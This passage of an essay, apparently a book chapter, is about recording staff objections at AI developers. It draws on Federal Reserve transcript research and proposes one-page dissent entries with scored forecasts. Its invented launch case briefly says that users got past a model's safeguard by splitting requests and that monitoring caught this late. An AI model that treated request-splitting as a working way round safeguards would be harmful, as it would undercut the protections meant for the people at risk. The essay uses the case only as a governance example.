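In the invented case, the company would probably have broken no rule if its 90-day deletion schedule had erased the researcher's warning, because a lawsuit became likely only after the attack. Her prediction that criminals might misuse the model wouldn't normally have made a particular lawsuit foreseeable. The message would have survived only if somebody had copied it into a file the company kept for another reason, such as the board's papers or the European documentation it kept for ten years.

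## Whether being on record changes what people say

A dissent record helps a later reader only if it shows what people thought. Critics of such records argue that keeping them changes what people say. The safety researcher in the invented case might soften her message, or not send it, if she knew that directors, regulators and perhaps a jury could one day read it. A colleague might instead object to every launch so that nobody could blame him later. A later reader would then wrongly take a lack of objections as agreement or, on finding fourteen objections, be unable to tell which were sincere.

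The argument has three premises:

- People who expect outsiders to read their words voice less disagreement.
- The disagreement they hold back would have been worth hearing.
- Some of the remaining objections are there only to protect their authors, and readers can't pick them out.

### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The best evidence on how publicity affects disagreement comes from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates and meets about eight times a year. The seven governors and the presidents of the twelve regional reserve banks all join the discussion, but only 12 of these 19 people vote at any one meeting. When Alan Greenspan was chairman, from 1987 to 2006, they first discussed the economy. Greenspan then proposed a policy, the others responded, and the committee voted.

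From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned of the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended the rule to new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

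Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody outside would read it with what they said once they knew anyone could. This is an unusually good natural experiment because the Fed adopted the new rule in response to political pressure, not because of anything about its discussions. It is imperfect because four members had heard about the transcripts somewhat earlier and the economy also changed in those years.

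Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use it. They studied meetings from 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member verbally disagreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Members did so less often after 1993, even after the researchers allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's own forecasts. As a check, Meade and Stasavage looked at votes, which releasing transcripts should not have affected because the Fed had always published them. They found no effect. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

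Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, shows how much disagreement the votes concealed over the same years. Dissents made up 7.5 per cent of official votes. In the discussion, 11.8 per cent of voting members' statements and 19.3 per cent of non-voting members' statements opposed Greenspan's proposed rate. (Meade first published 28 and 34 per cent and later corrected them.)

A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), covers a much longer period, examining 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. It counted members as disagreeing if they wanted a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point above or below the chair's proposal. Before the change, governors disagreed 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards, disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points among governors and about 4 among bank presidents. Publicity therefore seems to have reduced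 open disagreement without coming close to ending it.

The drop may have other causes. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, point out that members rarely disagreed with Greenspan even before 1993, that Meade and Stasavage studied a short period, and that several moderates joined the committee during that time. Greenspan may also have worked harder to get agreement.

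### Fewer questions and more numbers

Meade and Stasavage looked at whether publicity reduced open disagreement. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also looked for a benefit, reasoning that people who expect an audience may prepare better. They studied the same years and the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light. The table shows how the average member's contribution to each part of a meeting changed.

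| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | Down 10% (may be chance) | Down 16% |
| Questions | Down 3% (may be chance) | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members had begun to deliver longer, more scripted statements and to question one another less. Part of the drop in the number of statements may be due to the Fed's staff, who began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed brief interruptions.

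Many other things changed in the 1990s, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with members at the same meetings who had 20 more years at the Fed. Newcomers have more of a reputation still to make, so they should react more strongly to publicity. In the policy discussion, the number of statements newcomers made fell, relative to the veterans, by 34 per cent of the committee's earlier average, and the number of questions they asked fell by 52 per cent. Newcomers also moved towards the language that members typically used when they agreed with Greenspan. But in the discussion of the economy, for which members could prepare, newcomers cited more numbers and raised a wider range of subjects.

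Hansen and colleagues then measured influence by checking whether the subjects one member raised came up later in what others said. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. However, a newcomer who guessed what Greenspan wanted to talk about next would also look influential by this measure. But newcomers' influence within a single meeting rose too, and the researchers measured that from the discussion of the economy, where newcomers had become less like their colleagues.

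The two teams reached different conclusions mainly because they measured different things. Meade and Stasavage recorded only whether members disagreed, so they could not have detected better preparation. The teams also made different comparisons. Meade and Stasavage compared the whole committee before and after 1993. Hansen and colleagues estimated disagreement from the subjects members discussed and found no significant change in the average, only a difference between newcomers and veterans. When they compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's measure, the result pointed towards conformity but could have been due to chance. The evidence that members became more scripted is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hid their disagreements.

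Members could also have moved their real arguments out of the meeting. The committee largely follows the federal open-meetings law, which discourages the whole group from conferring in advance, but Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without those governors and their main results became stronger, so the private visits probably don't explain the results. An AI developer's staff face no such law. If every written objection went to the board, an executive could start asking for objections by phone.

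### Whether the missing disagreement mattered

Less disagreement is a loss only if the missing views would have improved the decision or given later readers accurate information. Gardner and Woolley tested whether members reasoned less once they knew their words would be published. Across every transcript from 1978 to 2007, the share of sentences containing words and phrases associated with reasoning rose from 14.3 per cent before the change to 18.6 per cent after it, but most of the rise began when Greenspan took over in 1987. After controlling for the chairman and other differences between meetings, they found that publication had no significant effect. Their method can't detect whether someone withheld the best argument, because it measures only how much members argued.

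Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how often members' recommendations were right, using a statistical model in which each member has partial information, a leaning towards higher or lower rates, and a wish to look competent and unbiased. According to the model, members were more likely overall to recommend the right policy when they expected publication, because they suppressed their usual leanings. If so, some of the disagreement that disappeared came from bias.

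The estimate depends heavily on the model, since nobody can observe the right interest rate directly. In the model, secrecy works better when the economy is booming and publicity works better in recessions, so the overall result partly reflects how likely each condition was. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every withheld objection is a good one.

Members also lost influence by dissenting in the years before anyone expected to see the transcripts. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2026) used the transcripts of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 to measure how closely the committee's decisions followed each member's preferred rate. A member's influence fell by almost 20 per cent for each vote against the majority in the previous four meetings. Even members who wanted a rate one percentage point away from their colleagues' were only about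 6 percentage points more likely to dissent formally.

The chair may have been punishing dissenters, or members may have dissented only once they knew they had lost the argument. Howes and colleagues can't fully separate these two explanations. If the punishment explanation is right, keeping an AI developer's records secret from outsiders would not remove the main deterrent to objecting, because the people who can punish objectors already know who they are.

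### From central bankers to a safety team

Like a safety team, the Fed's committee advises a dominant decision-maker. Howes and colleagues found that the committee's decisions followed the chair's preferences almost one for one and a governor's only about half as closely. A safety group that reports to a chief executive has no more power than a governor does, and often has less.

Fed officials are much harder to punish, though. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years and bank presidents serve renewable five-year terms, whereas an AI company can dismiss a researcher or leave her off the next project. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 might worry their colleagues, whatever the real reason for it. Families might also sue an AI developer after an attack on a hospital, whereas nobody sues central bankers over a badly chosen interest rate. An employee who imagines her words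 being read in court could be more cautious than the members of the Fed's committee.

Caution would probably also take a different form at an AI developer. Fed members have to attend the meeting and are expected to give a view, so a nervous member says something bland. A researcher has to decide whether to write at all, and a nervous one may write nothing. The Fed studies can't show how many people would make that choice, because they cover only people who were expected to speak.

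Two of the Fed results probably do apply to AI companies. First, junior staff are likely to react more strongly to being on record than senior staff, and AI companies often rely on junior staff to run the tests. Second, people who expect scrutiny are likely to bring better evidence. A researcher who knows that directors will read her page has a reason to run the test 40 times instead of five.

### Assigned critics and silent employees

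A company could try to avoid the problem by assigning people to object, since nobody can blame them for doing their job. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, pooled laboratory experiments on this in a 1990 review and found that decision-makers did better with a formal critique of a plan than with only an expert's recommendation.

But an assigned critic may be a poor substitute for a sincere one. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which somebody played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted the others to come up with more and better solutions than a devil's advocate did, even one who actually held the assigned view. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

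These were short laboratory exercises in which nobody risked a job, so they didn't test the main advantage of assigning a critic. A company could reasonably use both assigned and unassigned critics, as long as the log shows which is which.

Research on silence at work suggests that more employees might object sincerely if they thought it would make a difference. In a 2021 study, Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan combined earlier research with a survey of their own and found that speaking up and staying silent are not simply opposites. Speaking up was more closely linked to whether employees thought they could make a difference, while holding back concerns was more closely linked to whether they felt safe. Surveys of this kind can't establish causes, but hiding an objector's name may reduce silence without producing many new objections if staff believe that nobody will act on them.

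### Objections filed as insurance

A company that makes objecting safe and easy may get too many objections. Suppose 200 employees are entitled to object to a launch and 20 do, five of them with serious objections. A director with time to read 20 objections finds all five. Then an accident happens, and the company blames an employee who had no objection on file. At the next launch all 200 employees object, mostly with a sentence such as "this model could be misused". Five of the objections are still serious, but a director who reads 20 at random has about a 59 per cent chance of missing every serious one.

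None of the Fed studies measured this kind of self-protection, and the committee's members had less reason for it. But some members seem to have adapted their disagreements to an audience. Iaryczower and colleagues compared how often bank presidents disagreed with the chair with unemployment in their districts. After the change, the median president had an estimated 29 per cent chance of disagreeing when district unemployment was three percentage points below the national rate, and zero when it was slightly more than three points above. Before the change, the researchers found no consistent link. Presidents had always known about conditions in their districts, so they may have begun to speak partly for readers at home.

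Routine objections would also change how the people who receive them behave. An executive who gets 200 warnings before every launch learns that ignoring them almost never has consequences. He may also fail to notice one researcher's message among the others, and could truthfully say so in court.

A person may object partly to protect herself and still be right, so the company can't simply ban defensive objections. The researcher in the invented case might have written to the executive partly so that nobody could blame her later, but that motive wouldn't change how often the safeguard failed. A more practical approach than a ban is to make vague objections harder to file than specific ones.

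### What each remedy costs

An outside ombudsperson could keep the objector's name secret, confirm that she is qualified and pass questions to her. If the company later blamed her for the decision, she could ask the ombudsperson to prove that she had objected. This would protect her better than the State Department's practice of showing names to a few senior officials, under which some diplomats still got bad ratings. But readers would find it harder to judge her expertise. Courts could also demand the ombudsperson's list of names, hackers could steal it, and staff might not trust an ombudsperson paid by the company.

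Records of dissent could be released to the public after a fixed delay. The Bank of England publishes its meeting transcripts after eight years, and the Fed after five. Gardner and Woolley think that even five years was enough to protect deliberation, although members became more scripted. A delay has another advantage in AI, because most descriptions of a weak safeguard will be out of date by the time they are published. The drawback is that the public reads about the decision when the model is obsolete, the executives may have left and many deadlines for suing have passed. The delay should therefore apply only to the public, and the board should get the objection at once.

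A company could avoid exposing objectors by publishing only how many objections it received each quarter, how many it answered and how many led to a change. A company with 1,000 safety staff and no objections would need to explain why. But a low count would be as hard to interpret as the State Department's totals, and managers who expected outsiders to judge them by the total would have a reason to discourage people from filing. The number of objections that led to a change is harder to misread than the total, though a company could inflate it by making trivial changes.

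**A compulsory written reply.** If Sherf and her coauthors are right about why people speak up, guaranteeing a written reply may encourage objections more than anonymity does. Replies take time, however. Answering 14 objections to a launch at two hours each would take an executive 28 hours, probably in the busiest week of the year. He would be tempted to have lawyers write one cautious paragraph and use it for every reply. A company could limit the duty to reply to objections that name a specific failure and ask for a specific change, which would also discourage routine filing.

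Limiting each objection to one page leaves enough room for a mechanism, a figure and a request. It forces the author to choose her best argument, and it lets a director read 14 objections in an hour. The limit works less well for someone who thinks that several moderate risks add up to a serious one, because that case takes longer to make. The author could attach test results that don't count towards the limit, as long as the page makes sense on its own.

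If a dissent had to include a forecast that someone could score later, its author would have to say what she expects to go wrong, by when and with what probability. "This model could be misused" wouldn't qualify, so people who object only to protect themselves from later blame would have to make a prediction that could embarrass them. Over time, readers would also learn whose warnings tend to come true.

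Readers who use scores carelessly can end up punishing people for good warnings. Suppose an employee correctly estimates that a release has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That is a strong reason to delay it, but 49 times out of 50 no catastrophe will follow and the warning will look like a false alarm. It would take hundreds of such forecasts to tell whether the 2 per cent estimates were accurate or exaggerated. The employee should therefore also forecast a smaller problem that would happen sooner and more often, such as the relevant safeguard failing in ordinary use.

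Some of these remedies conflict. Readers can't judge an objector's accuracy over time if they don't know that the same person wrote all her forecasts. The ombudsperson could keep the score and report it without her name, but a distinctive record might still identify her. These remedies also can't show that the author wrote what she believed, and neither can a tamper-evident log.

### One page for one release

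The invented March launch shows how the remedies could work together. The company requires a one-page entry with a forecast, and the executive has to reply on the same page before he approves the release. He and the researcher forecast the same event, in which a customer gets past the safeguard within three months by splitting a request, and monitoring takes more than a day to detect it. An ombudsperson holds the researcher's name. The board gets the page in the first week, a regulator in the third month, and the company publishes it after five years.

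| On the page | Board, week one | Regulator, month three | Public, year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objector | "A member of the team that tested the safeguard" | The same; name available by court order | The same |
| Reason | Safeguard failed in 9 of 40 attempts when the user split the request | The same, with the test file | The same, without the wording of the requests |
| Request | Delay of six weeks to fix it | The same | The same |
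| Objector's forecast | 40% | 40% | 40%, scored |
| Executive's reply, with his name | "Monitoring will catch this. A rival already sells a comparable model." | The same | The same |
| Executive's forecast | 5% | 5% | 5%, scored |
| Result | Not yet known | It happened: one account, unnoticed for six days | The same, with the results of the other 13 objections |

In week one the model is already on sale, but the directors can still limit or withdraw it. Even without understanding the safeguard, they can see that two informed people disagree by a factor of eight about whether monitoring will work. They could ask for a daily check of accounts that split their requests, which would cost far less than a six-week delay. They could also ask the executive why a rival's product matters if monitoring is as good as he expects.

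By month three the regulator has evidence of an actual failure, which neither forecaster had in March. One customer got past the safeguard, and monitoring took six days to detect it. The regulator can ask what the company has changed since then. In the original story the attack on the hospital group came a year after the release, so there would still be about nine months to fix the safeguard. No American or European AI law now requires a company to hand over such a page, so the regulator would need the company's agreement or a new law to get it.

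Five years later, anyone can score the two forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The researcher scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 and the executive scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90. If no customer had got through, she would have scored 0.16 and he 0.0025.

One result doesn't show that the executive was careless, because events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Readers can learn more from the other 13 objections to the launch. If only two of those forecasts also came true, then 11 of the 14 objectors predicted failures that never happened, and an executive who doubted all of them in March had some excuse. But if he had given the researcher's warning the same 5 per cent as the vaguest of the others, readers could reasonably ask whether he had looked at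 her test results.

The page protects the researcher only partly. She wrote to the executive directly, so he knows who she is, and her colleagues could probably guess, because few people ran the tests. Sealing her name keeps it from the regulator's staff and the newspapers, but doesn't protect her from the person who decides on her next promotion. For that, the board would have to notice if her career suffered after she objected, and the ombudsperson would have to tell the directors whose career to watch.
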